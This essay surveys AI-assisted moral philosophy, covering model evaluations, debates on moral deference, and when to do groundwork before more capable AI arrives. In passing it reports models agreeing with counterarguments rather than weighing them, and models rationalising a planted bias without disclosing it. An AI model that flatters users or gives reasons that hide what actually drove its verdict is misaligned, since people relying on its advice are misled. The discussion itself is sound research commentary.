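# Preparing Now for AI-Assisted Research on Moral Questions

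## What AI-assisted moral philosophy is and how far it has come

Moral philosophy is the study of what is good, what is right and what people owe to one another. In AI-assisted moral philosophy, AI systems do part of that work. They may find and summarise literature, draft arguments or look for objections, and in the most ambitious projects they conduct the whole inquiry, from question to answer. Most of these systems are large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn to generate text by training on enormous amounts of writing.

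Much of moral philosophy consists of stating general principles and testing them against cases. One such principle is that one should always do whatever saves the most lives. It seems right when a runaway trolley is heading for five people and a bystander can switch it to a track where it will kill one. But suppose the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. This would also kill one person to save five, yet most people think it is wrong. A defender can revise the principle, say by adding that nobody may use another person's death as the means of a rescue, or keep it and argue that the reaction to the bridge case is a mistake. Either way, critics then look for a case that counts against the new position.

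*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a conceptual question as one that has no realistically accessible correct answer to check against and no widely accepted method for settling it, but on which people can make progress by considering and debating arguments. One example is whether utilitarianism (roughly, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall) is true. By contrast, whether a fast algorithm exists for splitting whole numbers into their prime factors is a mathematical question, because a proof would settle it and mathematicians agree on what a proof is. Whether a certain chemical causes cancer is an empirical question, which may be hard to answer, but researchers broadly agree on what evidence would answer it. Many real problems mix these kinds. For example, whether a list of conditions on a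 voting rule is consistent is a mathematical question, but which conditions a fair rule should meet is a conceptual one.

The second property may seem too generous, because it is unclear what counts as progress if nobody can check the answer. Cooper and colleagues reply that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob objects that it runs into trouble when the amount of well-being is infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that Bob's objection is sensible, that it is less central than the objection from trolley cases, and that it becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice has limited her claim to finite cases. Cooper and colleagues concede that their claim is hard to justify in theory. Their evidence is that both sides of long-running disputes often recognise the same arguments as important, and they have built a dataset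 of expert-rated arguments on that basis.

### Why AI developers need answers about value

Value research is inquiry into what is good, right or worth wanting, including what values developers should give to AI systems. Developers already take a position on that last question whenever they train a model to behave one way rather than another. Anthropic, which makes Claude, put Amanda Askell, who has a PhD in philosophy, in charge of "character training" (*Philosophers and Anthropic's Claude*, Daily Nous, 2025). Other decisions depend on philosophy less obviously. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) gives the example of a laboratory deciding how much authority to grant a research system that helped design the tests of its own reliability. How much a pass should count, and what risk it would justify, are partly ethical questions. Funders have also recognised the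 need for value research. The London School of Economics received $5.3 million for a group that will study, among other things, how to weigh the interests of humans, animals and perhaps artificial beings (Weinberg, *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives*, 2026). *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post that the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote while visiting the research organisation Forethought, gives a longer-term reason. One argument for handing important decisions to AI is that AI may come to reason about ethics better than people do, so the strength of the argument depends on how likely that is.

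### Tool, assistant and driver

AI can play three roles in this work, and the same model can fill all of them. The roles differ in how much of the philosophy a person still does.

When AI is used as a tool, it searches and edits while a person does all the thinking that matters. General-purpose chatbots are risky even for this, since they may cite sources that do not exist. *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* (Himmelreich and Meyer, 2026) introduces PhilLit, which is designed to produce comprehensive and reliable reviews of philosophical literature for researchers who are new to a topic. AI Impacts' *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* argues that AI's main value to philosophy will remain in this kind of help, because foreseeable language models can help people find their way around existing philosophy but will not by themselves write philosophy that is good or new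 enough to interest anyone.

When AI works as an assistant under close direction, it drafts the arguments while a person plans each step and judges each result. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dire Wolves and Deep Prompts* is one researcher's account of working this way with Gemini 2.5, a Google model now well out of date. The researcher used it to analyze a company's claim to have brought back the dire wolf. Gemini first compiled a 12,000-word report with 93 references, all of them real. The researcher then gave it five prompts: set the scope, list the people and values at stake, apply ethical theories, compare alternatives, and make recommendations. The resulting 5,000-word analysis would have passed for a first draft that a colleague had spent weeks on. Its list of affected parties was more complete than the researcher's own would have been, but it applied the ethical theories too shallowly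 and contained no new ideas. Prompts dedicated to a single theory produced much more depth, so the quality depended partly on the person giving directions.

A system that "drives" the inquiry, in Strohmaier's (2026) term, chooses for itself which arguments to develop and which objections to pursue. In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier expects such systems to carry out a significant portion of philosophical research. Clay and Ontiveros are building one, called Pensatura. Given a question, it divides the work among many AI tasks that investigate sources, develop arguments, examine objections and assemble an overall answer. It stores every argument with its premises and an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion, and that claim is also open to objections. It can then reuse or challenge the stored work in later inquiries. The prototype also tests the arguments it has managed to formalise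 with the proof assistant Lean, which checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. It already processes around 2 billion tokens, or word fragments, a day, but for now it handles only philosophical questions about AI research. In articles from 2021 and 2023, Clay and Ontiveros had deliberately left such systems aside because they thought them further off.

The AI's work gets harder to check from one role to the next. A reader can catch a false citation from a search tool in a minute. A bad step in a large web of linked arguments could take a person longer to find than the system took to make it. Lean can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but only in the parts that a person or program has formalized, and it can't check whether the premises are true.

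### What current models do well and badly

Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, compared AI and human answers directly. They followed 16 Chinese-speaking philosophy scholars and students from 2023 to 2025. Each year the participants wrote questions that they thought would best separate human from machine answers. Eleven professors answered one question each, and a language model answered all of them. The participants then rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them, on a scale of 1 to 5 for each of six qualities. The average scores were:

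| Year | Model | AI answers | Professors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the model led on all six qualities. Its lead was widest on coherence (4.7 against 4.0) and narrowest on originality (3.8 against 3.6).

These numbers should be discounted somewhat. Only about a third of the raters were professors, and most of the others were students or recent graduates. The professors who wrote the answers received 40 yuan a year, so they had little incentive to polish them. A good short answer to a set question also falls far short of a piece of research. On the other hand, GPT-4.5 is far behind the models of late 2026, so the scores probably understate what AI can now do on this task.

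In interviews, the same participants were much less impressed. They granted that the models were good at formal logic and at reproducing what philosophers have said, and they used them for tasks such as sorting out rival definitions of the sublime. But they found that the models didn't respond well to objections. One participant attacked a model's argument about free will by drawing an absurd conclusion from it, and the model either repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, suggests that some of this criticism may come from philosophers defensively raising their standards. That is possible, but the ratings and the interviews also measure different things. A model could write better single answers than a busy professor and still be bad at changing its position for good reasons.

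Models can also fail in the opposite direction. A critic quoted by Weinberg in *Mini-Heap* (2026) complains that ChatGPT tends to agree with a counterargument instead of weighing it. This is a serious fault in moral philosophy, where the method depends on knowing whether a counterexample should change your view. Strohmaier, who is optimistic about AI in philosophy, adds that the models dwell on minor technical points, struggle to produce truly innovative insights, and often write atrociously, with no sense of proportion.

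Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' answers above those of most undergraduates but below those of doctoral students and professional philosophers. This is one writer's impression, though it fits the mixed evidence reasonably well, and there are hardly any better measurements. Himmelreich and Meyer observed in February 2026 that the best models could complete software tasks that take an expert about 6.5 hours, up from 56 minutes within a year, but that nobody knew the corresponding figure for philosophy. Goodsell and Thornley's *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) is one attempt to find out. It invited essays written mainly by AI, which a committee of philosophers including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves will judge, with results due at the end of January 2027. In *A Request from an AI* (2026), Weinberg recounts how an AI agent that called itself Clips wrote an essay of about 2,300 words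 and then ran into the rule that every entry needs a human custodian.

### Has AI solved a philosophical problem?

On October 8, 2026, Strohmaier wrote that there were so far no well-documented cases of AI systems solving philosophical problems. Two days earlier, OpenAI had released 337 AI-generated results on open problems in mathematics, as Weinberg reported in *Those OpenAI Math Results* (2026).

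Strohmaier's remark still appears to hold, although a result in a specialist area could easily have gone unnoticed. Clay's November post on Pensatura describes a working prototype and asks philosophers to help decide what would count as success. An older study, *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (Vervoort and Nikolaev, 2025), comes closer to a counterexample. It tested chatbots on a kind of diagram that philosophers use to test theories of causation, and found that they could correctly identify the causes in cases that experts hotly dispute. But the philosophical result was a new definition of cause, which Vervoort and Nikolaev had to propose themselves in order to decide which answers were correct.

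It is less clear how much to conclude from this absence. Strohmaier points out that few philosophers have tried to use AI in this way and that developers have not specialised their systems for philosophical originality. Human philosophers have also settled few of the big debates, as Cooper and colleagues note. And a new answer to a conceptual question can't be checked the way a mathematical proof can, whether it came from a person or a machine. An AI system could therefore already have produced a good solution to some problem in ethics without anyone being able to document it.

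Philosophers are already using AI. In *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated* (2026), Noichl ran detection software on 11,954 papers published since 2021 and estimates that about 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involves some AI assistance. In the Daily Nous version, *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Noichl cautions that the figure varies with the detector and the threshold for false positives. According to Weinberg's *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (2026), journals have received a great many AI-generated submissions and some AI-written referee reports, and at least one has knowingly published a largely AI-written article.

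### Four kinds of groundwork

If AI systems will soon do much more of this work, some preparation may be worth more now than later. Groundwork is work that people do now mainly so that later AI-assisted value research is better directed, better checked or easier to use. There are four main candidates:

- Philosophers can state the open questions about value precisely and rank them, so that people with capable systems know what to ask first.
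- Researchers can collect considered judgments, which are moral judgments that people make with relevant information, time and calm, and without a stake that would distort them, before AI has shaped those judgments.
- Philosophers and AI researchers can build ways to evaluate philosophical output, such as sets of arguments that experts have already rated.
- Universities and others can train people to direct AI-written philosophy and to find what is wrong with it.

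## What makes a result in ethics usable

Each kind of groundwork assumes that someone will be able to use the results. A result in ethics is usable, for a person with a decision to make, if it meets four conditions:

- The person understands it, which means grasping why it would be true as well as what it says.
- The person has grounds to trust it.
- The person knows what it depends on, and so can tell when it would stop applying.
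- The person can connect it to the decision.

A result can meet some of these conditions and fail others. People trust theorems that Lean has checked even when they don't understand the proofs. They can also follow an argument without knowing whether its main premise is true.

### A verdict on salmon farming

Suppose the manager of a university's canteens asks an AI system whether it is wrong to farm salmon in crowded pens, and it answers only "yes." The system gives no reasons, so the manager needs other grounds for trusting the answer, such as the system's record on earlier questions. The manager also can't tell whether the answer would change for a farm with half as many fish in each pen, or for shrimp, and still doesn't know what to buy. Farming salmon this way could be wrong even if the canteens' orders had no effect on how many fish were farmed, and the canteens might end up replacing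 the salmon with chicken from a worse farm.

Now suppose the system adds its reasons: salmon can suffer, crowding makes them suffer a great deal, diners would lose little by eating something else, and it is wrong to cause great suffering for a small benefit. The manager can now see that new evidence about fish pain, or a less crowded farm, might overturn the verdict. The system still hasn't explained why it would be wrong to buy the salmon if it is wrong to farm them this way, but the manager now knows to ask.

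The reasons give the manager less basis for trust. The manager can check them, but the argument depends on how much suffering counts as great and how small a benefit counts as small, and the AI made those judgments. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared marking schemes that leading models wrote for moral analyses with schemes that people wrote for the same cases. The models' schemes captured 83 to 89% of the considerations in the human ones, which gives the manager some reason to think that the system hasn't missed anything obvious. But the comparison supports only the claim that models can find the relevant facts and see why they matter morally, not that they weigh conflicting considerations well.

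The stated reasons may also have little to do with how the system reached its verdict. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) points out that models can rationalise a planted bias without mentioning it, and that researchers can't yet look inside a model and confirm that a verdict rests on moral considerations. It proposes challenging particular steps of the argument instead, on the theory that an imitation of reasoning should break down under such questions. Here, one might ask whether the same principle would forbid farming mussels. The hidden process matters a lot if the manager relies on how the AI weighed the considerations, but hardly matters if the manager can check every step of the argument.

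### Whether a trusted verdict is enough

Would the bare "yes" be enough if the manager had very good reason to trust the system? Philosophers have debated the human version of this question for years. They call it moral deference when someone accepts a moral conclusion on another person's word without understanding the reasons for it.

Some moral deference is uncontroversial. A student may believe a history professor about which Nazi was the worst, because the professor knows more about what each of them did. Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath calls this impure deference in an interview on Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast (the episode *Sarah McGrath*). In pure deference, both people have the same facts, and one accepts the other's moral judgment as better. McGrath's example is a man who thinks eating meat is fine but has become a vegetarian because his wife told him it's wrong. This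 seems odd, though it wouldn't seem odd for him to turn left because she told him to. If an AI gives only a verdict, we can't tell which kind of deference is involved. The manager may be relying on the system's knowledge of fish biology, its view of how much fish matter, or both.

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills argues that pure deference falls short because it doesn't provide moral understanding. She defines this understanding as a set of abilities in *Moral Testimony* (2013). Someone who understands why crowded salmon farming is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong and give one in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reasons, identify the right reasons given the conclusion, and do both in similar but different cases, such as trout farming. These abilities help people judge new cases correctly, and they also matter to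 virtue. Hills argues that a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone said it was right does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right, so the action lacks moral worth.

On Hills's view, then, AI output should include reasons, but even good reasons aren't enough, because people acquire understanding by practice, as they do swimming, and can't simply receive it from someone else. Asking the manager about trout would show whether the salmon answer worked. Hills does allow that people whose own judgment is too biased or flawed may do better to find someone reliable and do what that person says.

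Hills also reports an objection from Julia Markovits. A patient who takes a medicine on a doctor's advice seems to act for a good reason, so why not someone who acts on moral advice? Hills answers that the doctor has expertise the patient lacks, and that in the moral case the adviser's action has a worth that the follower's action doesn't. That seems right about the person acting, but if the manager buys the same fish either way, the manager's understanding doesn't help the salmon. Schwitzgebel (2019), in *Should You Defer to Ethical Experts?*, makes a similar point by comparing ethics to archery. An archer in a contest wants to hit the target unaided, but a hunter who needs dinner should take any help available, and ethics outside the classroom is more like hunting. Schwitzgebel is still drawn to the other side and gives four reasons for it, but doubts that any of them is quite sufficient.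 One is that a community that defers too readily may settle too early on a wrong or partial view, which is more worrying if millions of people are consulting the same few AI models.

McGrath's *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009) and *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) treat our suspicion of moral deference as something that needs explaining, especially if there are objective moral truths that some people might know better than others. McGrath holds that deference is in principle no worse in ethics than in physics, and that people can gain moral knowledge by it, but that in practice it is hard to identify the experts. Anyone can test a weather app by going outside. When Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, disagree, we have no comparable way to tell who is right without using our own moral judgment, so people with poor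 judgment will choose poor experts.

McGrath thinks this is a difference of degree. For instance, if moral theorists all came to agree after some breakthrough, outsiders would have better evidence of who the experts were. Phillips (2020), in a review of McGrath's book *Moral Knowledge*, describes another source of evidence. Suppose you learn that a person you know to be thoroughly decent regularly does something you think is seriously wrong. You might reasonably become less sure that it's wrong. But evidence of this kind is weak, since it relies on a prior judgment about who is decent. So on McGrath's view, AI output most needs a credible record of reliability, which is hard to get. An explanation would be useful mainly as a way to check the output.

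*A defense of moral deference* (Enoch 2014) takes the most permissive of the three views. Enoch argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of doing wrong, and that this duty sometimes requires deferring to a moral expert. Suppose the manager thinks crowded salmon farming is fine, the AI disagrees, and the AI is right in four out of five such disagreements. If buying is wrong whenever the farming is, then buying carries an 80% risk of wrongdoing. Switching to lentils carries almost none, because it isn't wrong to leave salmon off a menu. On these assumptions the manager should defer, even to a bare "yes". Deferring on Enoch's view therefore requires a well-founded estimate of the AI's reliability and a clear account of the options. But justifying a figure like four out of five raises McGrath's problem again.

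Enoch agrees that deference seems "fishy" even when it is justified, and traces this to the emotions that usually go with moral judgments. We want people to care about the fish and their pain, but a manager who merely defers cares about avoiding whatever is wrong, which in this case happens to involve fish.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a different explanation, that moral deference seems suspicious because it looks like deferring to someone who is no better placed to judge than you are. If so, the suspicion should fade once an AI has clearly shown that it judges better than its users, though that again requires a way to show it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes a position between deferring and refusing to defer, in which users treat an AI's output as one reason among others and add it to their own evidence rather than letting it replace that evidence.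 This would keep people thinking and so preserve their own expertise.

All of these proposals assume that users will respond to good reasons or to a good record. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) found little sign of either. Participants faced everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others, and then received advice. In the first study, they rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI but found the two equally persuasive. In the second, they dealt with a real language model, which the researchers had altered for some participants so that it gave irrelevant and inappropriate advice at first. This didn't make its later advice less persuasive. In the third, the model backed its advice with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons persuaded people no more than none at all, while absurd ones may have put them off.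 People seem to check that advice isn't crazy and then go along with it. These were low-stakes questions, and someone making a large decision might be more careful. Still, users can end up deferring to an AI system even when it gives them excellent reasons.

### Does philosophy produce results at all?

Hills, McGrath and Enoch all assume that there are moral truths to pass on. By contrast, Dan Kaufman argues in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, an August 2026 post on the blog Leiter Reports, that philosophy will never produce a "pile of truths". He is answering defenders of AI research, who often say that nobody would care how a cure for cancer was discovered, so nobody should care how a philosophical truth was. Kaufman points out that credible disagreement has lasted for millennia on every significant question, including whether there are moral facts and whether consequences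 alone make actions right, and that theories keep returning after their supposed refutation. He adds that beauty, obligation and virtue presuppose human feelings and perceptions, which AI lacks. He concludes that philosophy is much more like literature than like science. In his view, it matters whose thought a philosophical work is, because the work expresses an outlook and a history as well as examining a subject.

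Replying to the post, David Wallace objected that the long record of disagreement is a selection effect. Philosophers once asked whether matter is made of atoms and whether the complexity of living things requires a designer. When people made lasting progress on such questions, the questions moved into the sciences, so philosophy is left with the unsettled ones. This is a good answer to the claim that nothing ever gets settled, but it gives limited reason for optimism about ethics, because observation and experiment did much of the settling. More relevant is Wallace's point that philosophers no longer defend chattel slavery, or the idea that rape is mainly a property crime against husbands and fathers. One commenter doubted that philosophy deserves the credit and warned that such agreement can reverse. Agreement can reverse, but that wouldn't show that the earlier view was false.

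A.B. Jimenez-Cordero gave a more modest defence. Even if philosophers don't know which theories are true, they know a lot about which arguments fail, which versions of a theory don't work, and why. Much of this work consists of trying many objections to a claim or many variants of a view, and AI may become better at it than people. Another commenter described "smaller truths", such as that one view has an unexpected consequence or that two views are incompatible. For example, philosophers disagree about whether one should always save the most lives, but they can agree that anyone who holds this view must accept pushing the man off the bridge in the trolley case.

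Conditional results meet some of the criteria for usability. One example is the claim that if a salmon's pain matters as much as the same pain in a person, then farming salmon in crowded pens is wrong. Its assumption is explicit, and people who reject that assumption can still accept the claim as a whole. But a manager can't use the claim to choose what to buy without first deciding how much a salmon's pain matters. An AI that produced thousands of such results would make the choices clearer but leave the hardest ones to its users.

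In a final response, Kaufman said that philosophy does make progress, though not the sort many philosophers imagine. This brings the two sides closer on results, but they still disagree about whether it matters who does the thinking. Wallace asked whether the value of a great book on free will, such as Daniel Dennett's *Elbow Room*, lies mostly in its effect on readers or in the process of writing it. Another reply was that the answer may differ for the author and the reader. Kaufman's case is therefore stronger for people who do philosophy than for people who need to use it. A philosopher can have good reason to refuse AI help because working through the problem is the point, while the canteen manager, who needs an answer about salmon, can reasonably care only about the argument.

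### Authorship as evidence

Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes at length a passage in which Eric Schwitzgebel argues that readers have their own reason to care who wrote a text. Schwitzgebel grants that a sound argument is sound whoever produced it. But readers have limited time and often can't check the details outside their own specialty, so they need evidence about which arguments deserve attention. Expert human authorship is such evidence, even if an AI had produced exactly the same words, because the expert chose each word with a sensitivity developed over years, while someone who approves an AI's draft may only be going along with it.

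A commenter on the Daily Nous post described losing this evidence. The commenter had always assumed that a difficult passage by a human author made sense and was worth the effort of understanding, but had no such assurance about a difficult passage by Claude. Dale Miller objected that publication in a leading journal is already such strong evidence of quality that human authorship adds little. Another commenter answered that published papers vary a great deal, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more deeply than the reviewers have.

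Schwitzgebel's argument, unlike Kaufman's, depends on human experts thinking better than language models, and it would weaken if that stopped being true. Readers could also judge quality by evidence other than authorship, such as expert ratings or a system's record on arguments that people have already examined closely. For now, Schwitzgebel's argument gives readers a practical reason to want provenance, a record of who or what produced a text and with what help.

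### What groundwork is worth if Kaufman is right

If Kaufman is right, each kind of groundwork would change in value, but some would still be useful. The list of open questions would lose the most value, at least as a list of problems for AI to solve, but it could still help people find the disagreements most worth having. Sets of rated arguments would keep some value as a record of which objections philosophers find telling, though a high rating wouldn't bring anyone closer to a final answer.

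The record of considered judgments might be worth more. Kaufman writes that the only longevity philosophers can hope for is that their "distinctive voices and perspectives should endure". To preserve voices and perspectives, an archive would need to keep people's reasons in their own words, with their names and circumstances. Their verdicts alone might be enough if the archive were meant only as evidence for testing theories.

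Training would also remain valuable, but its aim would change. Kaufman complains that philosophers with two dozen colleagues nearby are choosing to work alone with a chatbot, and that handing routine research to AI takes paid work from graduate students. On this view, teaching students only to supervise AI output would not be enough. They would need to learn to argue with each other, and they would need continued funding to do so.

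## Which work should be done before better AI arrives

A chemist who expects AI to transform drug discovery within a few years has little reason to spend those years searching for drugs by hand. Anything the chemist finds will help patients only until the new systems arrive, and then their discoveries will swamp it. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use drug discovery as an example of work that people should "punt" to later AI. Much of moral philosophy may be like this. The case for groundwork is that some useful work is different, and it rests on four premises:

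- AI will make philosophical labour cheap, so anything AI could do later has little lasting value if people do it now.
- Some of the material for value research will perish unless someone collects it soon.
- Some preparation takes years, however much labour is available.
- People need some things in hand before they can choose what AI should work on and check what it produces.

### Will philosophical labour become cheap?

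Bentham's Bulldog expects that if AI makes progress in philosophy, it will do so quickly, because philosophers mostly work by thinking and AI systems wouldn't have to wait for experiments. Philosophical skill might also come as a by-product of general intelligence, as it seems to have in human evolution. The ratings in which GPT-4.5 overtook the professors also support this expectation.

Even if AI makes answers easy to produce, the results may not be usable. Bentham's Bulldog estimates only about a 60% chance that the world could, even in principle, build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. Cotton-Barratt, in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* (2024), noted that AI systems' capacity for philosophy could keep up with their general intelligence or fall behind it.

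Most groundwork is useful only if AI produces a great deal of philosophy of uncertain quality, which is roughly what it has begun to do. If AI never becomes good at philosophy, people who prepared for it should have been writing philosophy instead. If it becomes so good that it can choose its own questions and prove its reliability to sceptics, it will need little preparation from anyone. Collecting material that would otherwise be lost is an exception, since even a brilliant system in 2035 couldn't go back and interview people in 2026.

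### Lost material, slow work and checking

The moral judgments people make before AI has influenced them are the clearest example of material that can't be collected later. Most other inputs to moral philosophy, such as published arguments, will still be available.

Opportunities to reach agreement can also disappear. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. While neither knows who will win, both may prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it has no reason to share. Rival schools of moral philosophy, such as utilitarians and Kantians, might similarly be able to agree now on how to grade AI arguments, because neither side knows whom the grades will favour. If capable systems start to favour one side, the other will have reason to distrust any standard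 proposed later.

The premise about slow work is true, but the sooner AI arrives, the more this premise favours short courses for people who are already trained. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people who stay in charge will rely partly on what they already know, and may not learn fast enough once change speeds up, which is a reason to train people early. But a student who starts a six-year doctorate now won't be ready to criticise AI philosophy in 2029.

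In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros (2023) give the fullest argument that philosophers must help direct and check AI. They argue that AI tools would help philosophers find literature, detect errors and think of alternatives, which would make them more likely to reach the truth. They expected useful tools within a decade, but thought the tools would be significantly less useful unless philosophers helped build them. They conclude that the profession should spend significant effort on such tools now, because philosophers should put effort into progress in proportion to how much they can increase it. The duty falls on philosophers as a group, so it lapses once enough of them are doing the work.

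The argument depends mostly on the step about philosophers' help. Clay and Ontiveros defend this step with an imagined tool that records how philosophical claims bear on one another. When the tool lists one claim as supporting another, a philosopher has to judge whether it really does. Philosophers could also link the tool to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, so that users could see which arguments the profession thinks strongest. Someone also has to work out when to trust such a system in areas where nobody has checked it.

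This is a good case for involving philosophers, but it doesn't show that they must start before the AI arrives, since they could wait and build the checks with its help. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that when change is very fast, getting help even a few months sooner could matter enormously, and that good data and well-scoped questions let people use new abilities as soon as they appear. So the checks should be ready when the AI is, but they don't need to be built a decade ahead.

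Cotton-Barratt ran an essay competition with AI Impacts that offered $25,000 in prizes. One of its many questions was what preparatory research would best help humanity to automate good philosophy before it needs to. The competition drew 90 entries, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, but one judge, Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, remarked that none of the essays seemed to directly address some of the best questions, especially those in the same group as the question about preparatory research.

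One of the four top prizes went to Gabriel Recchia for a simple proposal to build more datasets for skills such as catching errors and spotting misleading statements. People could build these without access to unreleased models. One of the judges, the philosopher Bradford Saad, became more convinced that big theoretical insights about automating philosophy are extremely hard to find. But he saw plenty of useful work that needs no breakthrough, such as tests of philosophical reasoning and small demonstrations of how an AI's philosophical mistakes could lead to disaster. These are the opinions of only a few judges, who favour modest work on checking over ambitious theory.

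### Ord's analysis of timing

The philosopher Toby Ord gave a general account of this problem in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He was writing about threats to humanity's survival and future, but his reasoning applies to any long project with a distant goal.

One reason to wait is that the further off a problem is, the harder it is to see what would help, an effect Ord calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making a certain kind of AI safer may find that the danger came from something else, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that later tools make it easy.

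Four effects favour starting early. Changing course helps more the sooner it happens. Self-improvement, such as education, brings benefits in all the years that follow. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, and Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people could very well produce a hundred hours of later work. Some projects also have serial depth, in which each stage must be complete before the next can begin, as with the floors of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure about this effect, because examples from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

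Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while early work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. He made an exception for specific research that shows which problems are real or attracts other researchers. Using today's models on a few real moral questions to see where they fail would qualify.

Most groundwork fits Ord's scheme well. Ranking open questions is a form of course setting, and training people is both self-improvement and growth. An archive of moral judgments fits less easily, because none of the effects he describes involves evidence that degrades over time.

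Ord offered these figures only as plausible guesses, and he assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. Twelve of those years have passed, and people can now study early versions of the systems they are preparing for, so nearsightedness should be a smaller problem than it was in 2014. Growth has also become less attractive, because it has less time to compound.

### A rule for sorting tasks

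These arguments suggest that, by default, people should leave a task to later AI if AI will be able to do it as well and more cheaply. They should still do it now if waiting would mean losing the material, finishing too late, or leaving the first large supply of AI philosophy without direction or checks, or if someone needs the answer before AI can give it.

| Task | Would waiting destroy the material? | Does it take years? | Does it help direct or check AI work? | When to do it |
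|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording considered judgments | Yes | Partly | Yes | Now |
| Training critics of AI philosophy | No | Yes | Yes | Now, with short courses first |
| Collecting expert ratings of arguments | Partly, as experts come to rely on AI | No | Yes | Now, with regular updates |
| Ranking open questions | No | No | Yes | A rough version now |
| Writing another defence of a standard theory | No | Sometimes | Hardly | Later |

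Suppose a philosopher plans a book defending utilitarianism against the usual objections. If the aim is to help later research, the book should wait. The objections will still be there in ten years, AI will probably be able to search for replies to them much faster, and nobody needs the book to direct or check that search. The philosopher may still have good reasons to write it. Hills would say that working through the arguments builds understanding, and someone who has done so may become a better critic of AI-written philosophy.

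Some direct work can't wait for better AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an AI told both to obey the US Constitution and to follow the President's orders. If the President orders something that might be unconstitutional, how confident must the AI be before it refuses? Developers need some answer before they deploy such a system, because a better answer five years later won't undo what the system did in the meantime.

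### An invented budget

The choice between direct work on moral questions and groundwork for later research depends heavily on how much AI labour will be available. As a made-up example, suppose a foundation can pay for 500 researcher-years of either. Later, AI will supply the equivalent of 50,000 researcher-years of moral philosophy, of which people will be able to use 10%, or 5,000. Groundwork will match direct work if it raises that share by one percentage point, to 11%, because this adds 500 usable researcher-years.

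If AI supplies only 5,000 researcher-years, the same groundwork must double the usable share, from 10% to 20%, which is much harder.

Both results rely on generous assumptions. All of the human work is usable, an extra usable year of AI work is worth as much as a human one, the AI labour certainly arrives, and nobody else would have brought about the same improvement. Relaxing them gives a more general formula:

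Break-even gain = (human years × share of them that is usable) ÷ (AI years × relative value of an extra usable AI year × chance that the groundwork makes the difference)

An extra year of AI philosophy could easily be worth much less than a human year, because the five-thousandth usable year may largely repeat the first thousand. Suppose it is worth a fifth as much, and there is a 25% chance that the AI arrives and nobody else would have done the groundwork. With 50,000 AI years, the break-even gain then rises from one percentage point to 20. With 5,000, it is 200 percentage points, which is impossible. But if people could use only half of the direct human work, all of these break-even gains would halve.

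The foundation could also split its researcher-years between groundwork and direct work. On the original assumptions, spending just 50 on groundwork would break even at a tenth of a point, and those 50 would probably go to the most useful tasks. The example therefore supports a modest amount of groundwork more strongly than a complete shift away from direct work.

### Wei Dai and the case for waiting

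Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, has long called for more philosophical work on AI. In 2026 Forethought interviewed Dai about topics including whether AI's skill at philosophy will inevitably lag behind its skill at coding, mathematics and science.

In an online exchange in October 2025, Dai complained that the few trained philosophers who worry about AI were spending their time on other things, such as forecasting. Dai aimed the complaint at Ord, who had just published an analysis of how AI models improve. Ord replied that he divided his research time about evenly between such analysis and philosophy. He suspected the philosophy mattered more, but said it was harder to tell whether it was on the right path and that fewer people wanted it. He thought AI researchers probably wouldn't use it unless its author also put a lot of effort into persuading the right people.

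A philosopher who had moved full-time into AI safety then argued for waiting. Saying anything useful about one of Dai's problems takes studying at least ten papers and probably writing a book, and even then a person is unlikely to reach a confident answer or persuade other philosophers. Derek Parfit spent decades on *On What Matters*, trying to settle the main questions of ethics, and convinced very few other philosophers. The philosopher thought it would be better to build AI assistants that accept correction and don't act on philosophical views of their own. These assistants could map every view on a question, with the objections, the replies and the replies to those, while human philosophers take whole careers to fill in a small part of that map.

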